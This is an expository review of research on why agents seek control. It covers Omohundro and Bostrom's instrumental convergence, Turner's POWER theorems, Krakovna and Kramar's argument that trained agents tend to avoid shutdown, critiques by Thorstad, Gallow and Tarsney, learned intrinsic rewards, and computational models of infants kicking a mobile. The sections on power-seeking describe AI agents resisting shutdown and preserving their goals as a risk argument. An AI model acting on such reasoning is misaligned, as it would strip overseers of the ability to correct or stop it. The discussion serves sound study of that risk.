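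Salge and colleagues describe a better test of a related hypothesis, that evolution makes organisms more empowered. An experimenter would evolve simulated creatures for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises. If it did, control would evidently have been useful to them. But creatures can evolve better eyes and hands, and so gain more control, without coming to want it. To find out whether they wanted it, the experimenter would still have to offer them something like the dial and the switch.

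## The argument that control is useful for almost any goal, 2008–2026

Agents that maximise empowerment seek control because their reward is defined in terms of it. According to a different argument, a competent agent would seek some control whatever its goal was, even if it didn't value control for its own sake and had never been rewarded for having it. This is because an agent that wants to fetch coffee, prove theorems or count birds will usually do better if it keeps running, has resources and can stop others from interfering.

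### Drives that are not urges

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that a goal-directed system will show unless something counteracts them. These drives have little in common with Clark Hull's, and the system need not feel any urge. A chess-playing robot that understood its situation would try to keep people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

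Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He claimed that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the main ones that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed: surviving, gaining resources and information, thinking better, keeping options open and preserving the agent's present goals. An agent that wants more paperclips, for example, has a reason to resist a change that would make it want fewer. Omohundro and Bostrom hardly use the concept of power in their original papers, but later writers have applied it to most of this list. Tarsney takes power to be the ability to influence outcomes in the world, which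 is close to control.

Some critics object that people seek power because evolution selected them for it, and that machines will have no such history. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that the argument rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, whatever an agent's history, and not on inferences from humans to machines.

### One room on the left, two on the right

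Bostrom did not say how wide a "wide range" of goals has to be. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Alexander Turner, the first author, later argued that training could make power-seeking intrinsic.) In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent discounts future rewards at a rate γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^*k* times its full amount. The optimal value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible.

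An agent has power in their sense if it could do well under many different reward functions. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is the average optimal value of a state with two adjustments:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [ optimal value of *s* − reward at *s* ]

The formula subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Anyone using the formula has to choose which reward functions to average over and how likely each one is.

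Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room that it can never leave, and the right path leads to a junction from which it can enter either of two more such rooms. Every place has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In the left room, the agent's POWER is 1/2, because it can only collect that room's reward. At the junction, its POWER is 2/3, because it can pick the better of two rooms and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3.

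For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, the optimal choice depends almost entirely on the reward in the room it ends up in. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal two times in three. With nine rooms on the right, it would be optimal nine times in ten. For a less patient agent, the reward at the junction matters too, and the probability that going right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.5 this is only 58 percent. An agent that values only its next step is as likely to prefer one side as the other, because the extra room on the right doesn't affect its choice.

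Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to shutdown. If the agent can never leave the shutdown state, that state is like the room on the left, and the states it could reach by staying on are like the rooms on the right. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player to avoid an adjacent ghost, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

### What "most" counts

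The two-in-three result assumes that rewards are independent and equally distributed, which isn't true of anyone's goals. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't need this assumption, because they rely on counting the ways rewards can be rearranged. For example, any three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The left room is best in two of them, and one of the right-hand rooms is best in the other four.

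The general condition is a symmetry in which the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. They do if swapping some states in pairs turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. When this condition holds and a reward function makes left the better choice, making the same swaps in that function produces one that makes right better. Different left-favouring functions always turn into different right-favouring ones, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements of a reward function.

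"Most reward functions" therefore means at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function, leaving out ties. The proof doesn't show that all rearrangements are equally likely, so it doesn't predict which goals real agents will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

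A move that leads to less POWER can still be more likely to be optimal. In one small example, one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the second move has a 2/3 chance of being optimal for a randomly drawn reward. This can happen because POWER averages how much the agent could gain, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often a move comes out ahead.

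### Averaging over goals

Empowerment, the number of bits an agent's actions can send to its own future observations, is defined without reference to goals. It mistakenly ranks a dial with 1,024 settings between 5.00 and 5.01 degrees above a switch between 5 and 20 degrees. POWER averages over goals, so it may avoid such mistakes, depending on which goals are in the average.

| How goals assign rewards | POWER with the dial | POWER with the switch |
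|---|---|---|
| At random and independently for each setting | 0.999 | 0.667 |
| By closeness to a preferred temperature | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the first row, having the dial lets the agent pick the best of 1,024 random draws, while having the switch lets it pick the best of two. In the second, its preferred temperature could be anything from 5 to 20 degrees, and its reward falls steadily from 1 for an exact match to 0 for a difference of 15 degrees. The dial keeps it at about 5 degrees, on average 7.5 degrees from its preferred temperature, while the nearer of the switch's two temperatures is on average 3.75 degrees away. POWER gives the sensible answer only if its user already knows that hardly anybody cares about a difference of a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

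Turner and colleagues object to empowerment for other reasons. It requires an arbitrary horizon, and in one of their examples its value keeps switching as the horizon changes between odd and even numbers of steps. It can also fail to reflect how much control an agent has over its route. In another example, the agent can reach equally many places at every step from either of two starting points, but from one of them an early choice also fixes a later one. Empowerment is the same at both, while POWER is usually higher where the agent can make the two choices separately.

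The two measures also suggest different behaviour once an agent has control. Suppose the agent at the fork could wait at the junction indefinitely. An agent that maximises empowerment would stay there, with three places within one step's reach, because entering a room would leave it with no influence. A very patient agent with random rewards would stay only if the junction itself had the highest reward, which happens one time in four. Half the time it would go through the junction, enter one of the rooms beyond and remain there. The junction is useful to this agent as a route to other places, and the agent gives up its options once it has used them to get where it wants to be.

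### Agents that are not optimal

All of this assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, which can give odd results. By this standard, someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some ticket would win. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring POWER by the best course of action the agent knows, so that the measure rises as the agent learns.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure chooses between these outcomes using an adjustable setting, such as a list of utilities. They call the procedure retargetable toward survival if rearranging any setting that leads to death gives at least one setting that leads to survival. If each setting that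 leads to death gives *n* that lead to survival, and no two give the same one, then the settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least *n* to 1.

A procedure that picks the ending with the highest utility meets this condition, with *n* = 2. So does one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random also meets it, because it favours survival whatever its setting. The only example that fails the condition is a procedure that always walks into the ghost.

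The tendency to stay alive depends on the agent choosing between outcomes rather than actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. If four of them were deadly and only climbing down were safe, a procedure that assigned utilities to actions without regard for where they lead would pick a deadly one under most settings, because there are more of them.

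Whether changing the rewards can change where an agent goes also depends on the agent's ability. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no change to the rewards for keys and swords could have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explored much better and could probably learn to go wherever the rewards were. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power.

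### Goals that survive training

Training rules out most possible reward functions, so instead of counting them all, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. An agent trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level might have learned to pursue the coin or to reach the end. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, and some agents did run past the coin when researchers moved it.

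The trained agent may then face a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and carrying on would let it return again and again to any of *n* other states. If the agent is patient enough, repeated visits add up, so shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than that of each of those states. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any one of them therefore turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. Neither shutdown nor the other states came up in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one. Each goal that favours shutdown thus has *n* counterparts that don't, so at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 percent if there are nine such states.

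Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this requires. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit. The world must have finitely many states and actions, no rewards may be negative, and the agent must be patient. Finally, no state the agent saw in training can be reachable from the new situation. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption, because if an agent generalises, its training will influence how it values unfamiliar states, and the swapped goals will no longer be equally likely.

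### One objective and one variable

Counting goals is unnecessary when an agent's objective is known. *Agent Incentives* proves that a causal diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. A recommender system rewarded for clicks has such a path through its users' opinions.

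The remedy proposed there is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of what users originally liked. Changes in users' opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them, though its posts might still do so as a side effect. An observer who saw only that opinions had shifted could not tell whether the system had been trying to control them.

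The test is reliable only if the diagram is right about what causes what. Even then, whether an incentive exists, and how strong it is, depends on the numerical relationships the arrows represent.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's inference from what is useful to what agents will pursue has attracted the most criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent has a reason to pursue what is useful to it, but its other concerns may outweigh that reason. He adds that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open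 and avoiding shutdown don't establish that claim.

Thorstad also tries to turn the counting argument against itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can wander and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. Engineers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, so shutdown being a single state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

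This is a good objection to treating the count as a prediction, and the dial with 1,024 settings shows the same weakness. It is a weaker objection to Omohundro's informal argument, which doesn't rely on counting states. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so while it is off or in Dreamland.

Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to having those values, and listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related argument that if the theorems assume nothing about how designers choose an agent's rewards, they show at most that designers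 should choose with some care.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, since it takes training into account. But it assumes that training does not affect how the agent values new situations, an assumption Thorstad disputes. Settling the matter would require evidence about which goals training produces.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that rational agents would then be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and keep more options open. He does not find a general bias toward acquiring resources or power, and concludes that instrumental convergence at best weakly supports Bostrom's fears. According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer others to interact with.

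One agent can have more control without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has complete power over the order. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person's power starts to limit the others'.

### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney defends a moderate version of the thesis. He describes an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. If one position offers every option another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more options. If that position also extends the other's options in every direction, as extra money might, practically any agent that cares what happens will choose it.

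Gallow had warned that it is easy to define power so that it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what agents will give up for power. In the second case, practically any agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position, provided the risk was small enough.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. With the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice and leave the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the agent's expected utility with each power.

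| Agent | Power to rule one out | Power to favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the second wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Nobody can predict which power an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

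Near-absolute power avoids the problem, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty has both of these powers and nearly every other. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence would be a much better guide to agents with a real chance of such power, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life, convergence may be a poor guide. An agent might also simply dislike seeking power.

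### Different agents with the same policy

The theorems describe which choices serve a goal, or which outcomes a procedure tends to select, but not how the agent arrives at its choice. For example, the cleaning robot with the map and the one with the lucky accident may follow the same optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser has no goal, yet it survives two times in three. A proof that control is useful for most goals therefore can't show that any agent has control as an instrumental subgoal, meaning something its own reasoning has picked out as a means.

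It is also not evidence against intrinsic value. A robot rewarded for every door it can get through is also maximising a reward function, but that function rewards control directly. And if control is useful in as many situations as Omohundro supposed, an agent that learns only by repeating rewarded actions would have many opportunities to start valuing control for its own sake.

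## How a useful means can become part of the reward, 2009–2025

If control is useful for most goals, each agent could discover this by reasoning or by trial and error. But a process that selects among many agents could also produce learners that find control rewarding from the start. Robert White made this argument about effectance in 1959 but had no way to test it. Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) turned the idea into a search that a computer can run.

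### A search for the best reward

Their framework has two levels. The outer level is fitness, a score for an agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it eats. The inner level is a learner that never sees this score and adjusts its behaviour only to a reward function. The experimenters try many reward functions, let new agents live with each one in a range of environments, and keep the one whose agents score highest:

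best reward function = the *r* that maximises average fitness over the lives of agents that learn from *r*

The obvious candidate reward function matches the fitness measure exactly, so the agent earns a point for each meal and nothing for anything else. The search includes this function, so the best one it finds can't do worse. The experiments test whether another reward function does better.

A reward function stays the same in every environment, so it can capture only what is true in all of them, for example that food comes in boxes. The agent has to learn where the boxes are in each one, and it stores what it learns as value estimates.

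In the first experiment, only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per time step. Some larger ones kept agents drinking so much that they ate too little.

### Boxes that pay before they hold food

The second experiment resembles Harlow's puzzle, which his monkeys took apart without being given food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe it most fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent lives on a grid of 36 cells, divided by walls into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step and then opens fully. Any food inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat during that one step. An open box closes with a probability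 of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

In one condition, the agent, a model-free learner, lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The table compares the best reward function when food came late with the best one that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry.

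| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best food-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so only the differences between rewards matter. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent gets −0.01 instead of −0.05 when it opens a box, a bonus of 0.04. Eating earns 0.35 to 0.55 more than ordinary hunger, so the bonus for opening a box is about a tenth of the bonus for eating.

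Agents with this bonus opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when doing so brought no food. By the time food appeared, they had learned the way to both boxes, and they ate at a nearly steady rate. Agents with the food-only reward still had to discover that boxes contained food. They usually settled beside one box and waited for it to close, while agents with the bonus ran back and forth and ate from both. A bonus for opening boxes also outperformed the food-only reward when food was available all along.

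The agent opened boxes in the first half because opening them was rewarding in itself. Its reward included opening boxes because doing so had helped other agents eat. Learned value can't explain the behavior, since no box had yet fed the agent, and neither can planning, since the agent had no model to plan with.

It is less clear that the reward was for control. The agent got its bonus whenever a box was half-open, and only the agent could open one. If boxes had sometimes opened by themselves, a passive agent that saw the same boxes open would have received the same bonus. None of the 54,000 candidate rewards measured influence, so the search could not have selected a reward for influence. A better test would add empowerment to the candidates and vary which objects respond to the agent and which move by themselves from one life to the next. A reward for half-open boxes would then often be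 useless, and a general reward for control might be selected.

### Making up for an agent's limits

An agent can get more food when it is rewarded for something besides food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limits. They separate the designer's goal from the goal built into the agent, and argue that the two should often differ when the agent can't plan, see or learn well enough to pursue the designer's goal directly.

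They varied one such limit, the number of steps an agent could plan ahead. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with one for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current location. With zero steps of planning, the bird moved at random and no reward could help it. With eight, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the extra reward did not help. In between, the extra reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning.

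In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when they were in the same spot. It also wrongly assumed that what it currently saw was all it needed to know.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Best combined reward | 745 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 1,153 |

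The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than chance because its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The best combined reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating, but a bird that kept track of where the worm could be ate over 50 percent more than the bird with that reward.

The best reward depends on the agent's limits. In another of their worlds, the shortest way to the worm led through a dark room where the agent's sensors confused two locations. The best reward heavily penalised places that the agent's model predicted badly, so the agent walked around the room. A reward for curiosity like Schmidhuber's would have drawn it into the room. These extra rewards were for exploring and avoiding confusion, and again none was for control as such.

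### Better planners and longer lives

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would need no extra reward. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about people. If people fully understood how the world works, they would have the most descendants by wanting only descendants, and a separate desire for food or sex would only get in the way. More experience should have the same effect as better planning. Singh and colleagues point out that in a stable world, a learner that lives long enough and can represent its situation well will eventually find the best policy with food as its only reward.

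The switch that lights a lamp and sometimes drops food can show how this applies to control. Suppose the food stops for 90 turns and then comes back for a while. Fitness is 1 for each piece of food minus 0.1 for each press, and lighting the lamp adds nothing. The learner stops pressing after four presses without food, so it never detects that the food has returned. The effect-seeker, which gets an intrinsic reward from lighting the lamp, presses the switch every turn. The planner is told when the food stops and when it returns.

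| Agent | Fitness if food returns for 20 turns | Fitness if food returns for 5 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 18 | 4.5 |
| Learner | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Effect-seeker | 9 | −4.5 |

Whether selection favours the effect-seeker over the learner depends on how long the food is absent and how long it lasts when it returns. The planner, which has no intrinsic reward for control, beats both. A learner that occasionally pressed at random would also rediscover the food, though more slowly.

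As agents get better at planning, selection should be less likely to give them a reward for control. They may still seek just as much control, because a good planner will pursue it wherever it is useful, and an agent that already has such a reward may keep it. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results don't show what happens when an agent with a reward suited to shallow planning learns to plan deeply. It might become better at pursuing that reward.

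### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

An exhaustive search works only for very simple reward functions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that produces a reward from everything the agent has experienced so far in its life. Each new agent starts out behaving at random and learns only from the network's rewards, so only the network carries learning from one lifetime to the next. The researchers calculate how a small change in the network would have changed the agent's learning, and therefore its total score on the real task, then adjust the network to raise that score.

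In one task, an agent needed a key to open any of three boxes. The task gave no reward for the key itself, and the contents of the boxes varied from one lifetime to the next. Agents trained directly on the task's own rewards never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward fetched the key and explored the boxes almost as well as possible. Mohamed and Rezende's agent had also gone for a key, but they had written its empowerment objective themselves, whereas here fetching the key became part of the reward without anyone putting it there.

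The learned reward could also stop rewarding a means. In a set of empty rooms with a hidden goal, it encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return directly to it in later attempts. Two standard rewards for novelty and curiosity kept agents exploring even after they had found the goal. In another task, where the values of two objects swapped every 250 attempts, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the object it currently preferred shortly before each swap.

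A reward specifies what to achieve, and the agent has to find out how. When researchers reversed the effects of the agents' movement commands, new agents could still learn from the previously learned reward, while policies carried over from earlier training did badly. When the commands were unchanged, the best of those policies did better than new agents trained with the learned reward, because the agent using it didn't have to start from scratch.

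### A stand-in for value

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a general account of why such extra rewards work. A learner's value estimates are often wrong, and a well-chosen extra reward pushes them toward what an ideal learner would expect. They divide the true value of an agent's position into two parts:

value = value of information + value of opportunity

The value of opportunity is the reward an ideal learner could expect from its present situation if it knew only what it knew at the start of its life. The value of information is how much more reward it can expect because of what it has learned since. Exploring an empty part of a maze has informational value because it narrows the search, while watching a flickering television has none.

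Lidayan and colleagues classify empowerment as a signal of both what an agent can usefully learn in a situation and how much the situation is worth. It draws the agent toward useful learning and away from situations it would otherwise overrate, such as dangerous ones. On this account, a reward for control helps to the extent that control goes along with these two values and hurts where it does not, as with the dial whose 1,024 settings all leave the room cold.

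An experiment with a simulated car in a valley demonstrates the danger of rewarding a useful means. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to gain speed by first climbing the opposite slope. Early in training, an extra reward for distance from the bottom taught the car to climb higher. Later, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the run and stopped the extra reward.

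There is a known way to prevent this, which is to pay only for changes. The designer chooses a measure φ of how good a situation is and sets

extra reward = γ × φ(after) − φ(before)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Take φ to be empowerment on the open grid, with one-step values of 1.58 bits in a corner and 2.32 bits on open floor. Ignoring the discount, an agent that walks from the corner to the open floor earns 0.74 in all, loses 0.74 if it walks back, and earns nothing by standing still. If it earned its full empowerment at every step, it would collect 2.32 each time it stood still, and it might never leave to do its task.

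Lidayan and colleagues extend this method to measures that depend on everything the agent has seen, and prove that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged. They also prove that, for an ordinary learner whose measure depends on its history, the extra reward eventually becomes harmless if the measure has an upper limit and never falls. When they gave the car extra reward for increasing the farthest distance it had reached, it learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid the goal.

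### Lasting or harmless

Singh and colleagues had already argued that rewards which leave the best policy unchanged cannot do everything that intrinsic rewards do. Rewarding the agent for changes in a measure of its situation has the same effect as starting it with different value estimates, which learning gradually erases. In the box world, though, the bonus had to last through 10,000 steps without food. For the bird that couldn't see its worm, the best policy according to its faulty model was to stay stuck, so an extra reward that preserved that policy could not have freed it.

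A limited agent may therefore need a reward strong enough to change what it ultimately does, but such a reward can also make it neglect its task. In the box experiment, agents with some reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the winning function did, but they didn't stop to eat. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents abandoned their task for an internal reward they could trigger directly. Abandoning the task wasn't the best way to earn that reward, so the failure came from how they learned as well as from what they were rewarded for.

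*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites an earlier study's prediction that searching for rewards would help most with short agent lifetimes, changing environments and a wide range of environments. But because a search selects rewards by their average results, it can keep a reward that does badly in a few environments or would do badly in an untested one.

### What "intrinsic" describes

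Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Sex is more closely tied to having descendants than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses different terms. An organism's terminal goal is to persist long enough to replicate, and everything else is instrumental, including a bacterium's movement toward food, so hunger would be too.

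Neither usage changes the facts about the learner. An agent with the bonus would keep opening the boxes even if they stayed empty for good, just as the effect-seeker keeps lighting its lamp, regardless of why the search selected the bonus. The experiments require an outer process that compares rewards across many lifetimes, so they don't show whether a means can become an end while a single agent trains.

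The box world's whole reward function is a list of seven numbers, so it is easy to see what is intrinsically rewarding there. This is harder to see in Zheng and colleagues' network, which rewards exploration only until the agent finds the goal. An agent with a similar reward for control might give up control as soon as it stopped being useful, much as a planner would, even though control had been intrinsically rewarding until then.

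## Infants and children reconsidered with computational models, 2010–2026

Researchers cannot directly observe what a real infant finds rewarding, but they can simulate an infant with a reward they choose, or with none, and see whether it behaves like a baby. Since 2010 several groups have done this, mostly for the experiment in which a ribbon joins a baby's leg to a mobile. Babies kick more when their kicks move the mobile, and at least four very different mechanisms reproduce this result in simulation.

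### Kicking more without wanting control

The simplest of the simulated infants is the "babybot", which Zaadnoordijk and colleagues published in 2018. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having four limbs, each with three positions, that can move up, move down or hold still. Whenever a movement sets off the mobile, the babybot becomes more likely to repeat it. It keeps no record of what its movements cause and makes no predictions. Even so, the limb connected to the mobile soon moves more than the others, and the babybot's learning follows much the same course as an infant's.

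Zaadnoordijk and colleagues wanted to show that extra kicking is poor evidence that babies understand they are moving the mobile. Their babybot is rewarded when the mobile moves, so it corresponds to a baby that kicks only because it likes seeing the mobile move. Sen and Gredebäck point out that early researchers explained the kicking in much the same way.

Kelso and Fuchs (2016) did without a reward altogether. Babies move their legs in a rough rhythm, so the model treats the leg as one oscillator and the mobile as another, with the ribbon coupling them. *Individual differences in how infants change behaviours from spontaneous to instrumental* (2025) uses a model of this type, in which a quantity δ speeds up the leg:

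rate of change of δ = *a* × *y*² − κ × δ

*y* is the mobile's displacement, and *a* and κ are constants. When the leg swings the mobile, the first term raises δ, so the leg speeds up and swings the mobile more. The second term makes δ decay, which limits the growth. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker starts to howl for a similar reason, and neither case involves wanting anything. Kelso (2016) concludes that the baby "realizes it can make things happen", although nothing in the equations represents such a realization.

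As written, the equation for δ makes the leg speed up whenever the mobile moves, whoever moves it. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) used infrared cameras to track the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months. The mobile was still at first. When an experimenter then turned it independently of the infants' movements, their foot movement fell by 34 percent instead of rising. The infants then controlled the mobile for up to six minutes before the experimenters removed the ribbons.

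| Part of the session | Foot movement (metres per minute) |
|---|---|
| Experimenter moves the mobile | 6.07 |
| First minute of control | 6.42 |
| Each infant's most active minute of control | 10.12 |
| After the ribbons come off | 10.30 |

The fall is good evidence against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites babies into kicking. Babies may still enjoy the sight, since people also hold still to watch things they like.

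The later rise is less impressive than it looks, because picking out each infant's most active minute would give a high figure even if activity varied at random. If the 34 percent fall applies to the same measure, the infants were already moving about 9.2 metres a minute before the mobile moved. The parts of the session also came in a fixed order, and no yoked group went through the whole session, so growing restlessness could have contributed to the high figures at the end.

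Once infants had control of the mobile, they typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for two or more. At first, the infant whom Sloan and colleagues analysed most closely froze each time the mobile turned. The researchers argue that the pauses are informative, because a baby that never stopped moving could not rule out that something else was driving the mobile.

Some infants then became much more active within about a minute. Sloan and colleagues interpret this as the sudden discovery of control and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Physical systems usually fluctuate more just before such a change. Some of the infants did too, but others fluctuated less. Because the researchers have an explanation for both patterns, the comparison is hard to test. In Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* (2024), Sloan and Kelso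 add that one girl doubled her activity, a clear success by the usual count of kicks, without showing any of their signs of discovery.

### Kicking to find something out

John Watson thought babies smile at a responsive mobile because they take it for a social partner. Butko and Movellan (2010) turned this idea into a calculation in *Detecting contingencies*, using an experiment that Movellan and Watson had run with ten-month-olds. Each infant sat in front of a box-shaped robot that either made a sound whenever the infant did or repeated the sounds from another infant's session. The infants who got replies vocalised five times as much. One boy, Baby-9, made seven sounds in 43 seconds and fell silent after each, as if waiting for an answer.

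The simulated baby does not know whether anyone is responding to it, and it is rewarded for reducing that uncertainty. Uncertainty is 1 bit when the baby thinks a partner is as likely to be there as not, and 0.08 bits when it is 99 percent sure either way. The best strategy was to make a sound, wait about two and a half seconds while a person would usually reply, and make another sound only when the baby was much less sure about the rate of replies than about the background noise. The simulated baby made six sounds in 43 seconds, an average of 5.92 seconds apart, compared with 5.83 for Baby-9.

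Butko and Movellan took the timing of replies from four people, aged 4 to 35, who talked to a robot, rather than fitting it to the boy's behaviour. But he is only one baby, and they chose him because his behaviour was so striking. They showed that ordinary reinforcement learning could reach a nearly perfect strategy within 60,000 vocalisations, about as many as an infant would make in ten months at 200 a day.

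A baby who seeks only information wants to know whether he has influence, but does not care whether he does. As Butko and Movellan point out, Baby-9 would have been just as happy to learn that the robot was ignoring him. He should also lose interest once he is sure either way. Infants with mobiles keep kicking for many minutes after they have evidently learned which leg works, so if they want information, it must be about more than whether the mobile responds.

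Spisak and colleagues built a simulated infant that keeps looking for surprises. Its neural network sends out 600 muscle commands, which move the four limbs with some random noise, and predicts how the mobile will respond. A separate table stores an interest score for each limb at each of ten activity levels. A badly wrong prediction sets the score for the limb's latest activity level to the maximum of 1, and each correct prediction lowers it by 0.1, so ten correct predictions in a row are enough to bring it to zero. Training pushes the network both to predict better and to try whatever currently has the highest score, so the simulated infant moves on to other activity levels as it learns to predict their effects.

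In 20 runs with a mobile that was either on or off, and 20 with one that responded in proportion to the movement, the simulated infants came to move the limb connected to the mobile more than their other limbs. They were also more active than simulated infants that received a replay of the same mobile movements. But they took more than a minute to favour the connected limb, while the six-month-olds in the studies Spisak and colleagues used for comparison did so within the first minute.

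They then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without learning from its prediction errors, the network could not distinguish the connected limb from the others. The same happened without the push toward interesting activity, and the network also moved less. With only 50 muscle commands instead of 600, more runs failed. Some noise in the limbs helped, but almost none or a great deal prevented learning. Removing the pull toward a normal level of activity made hardly any difference.

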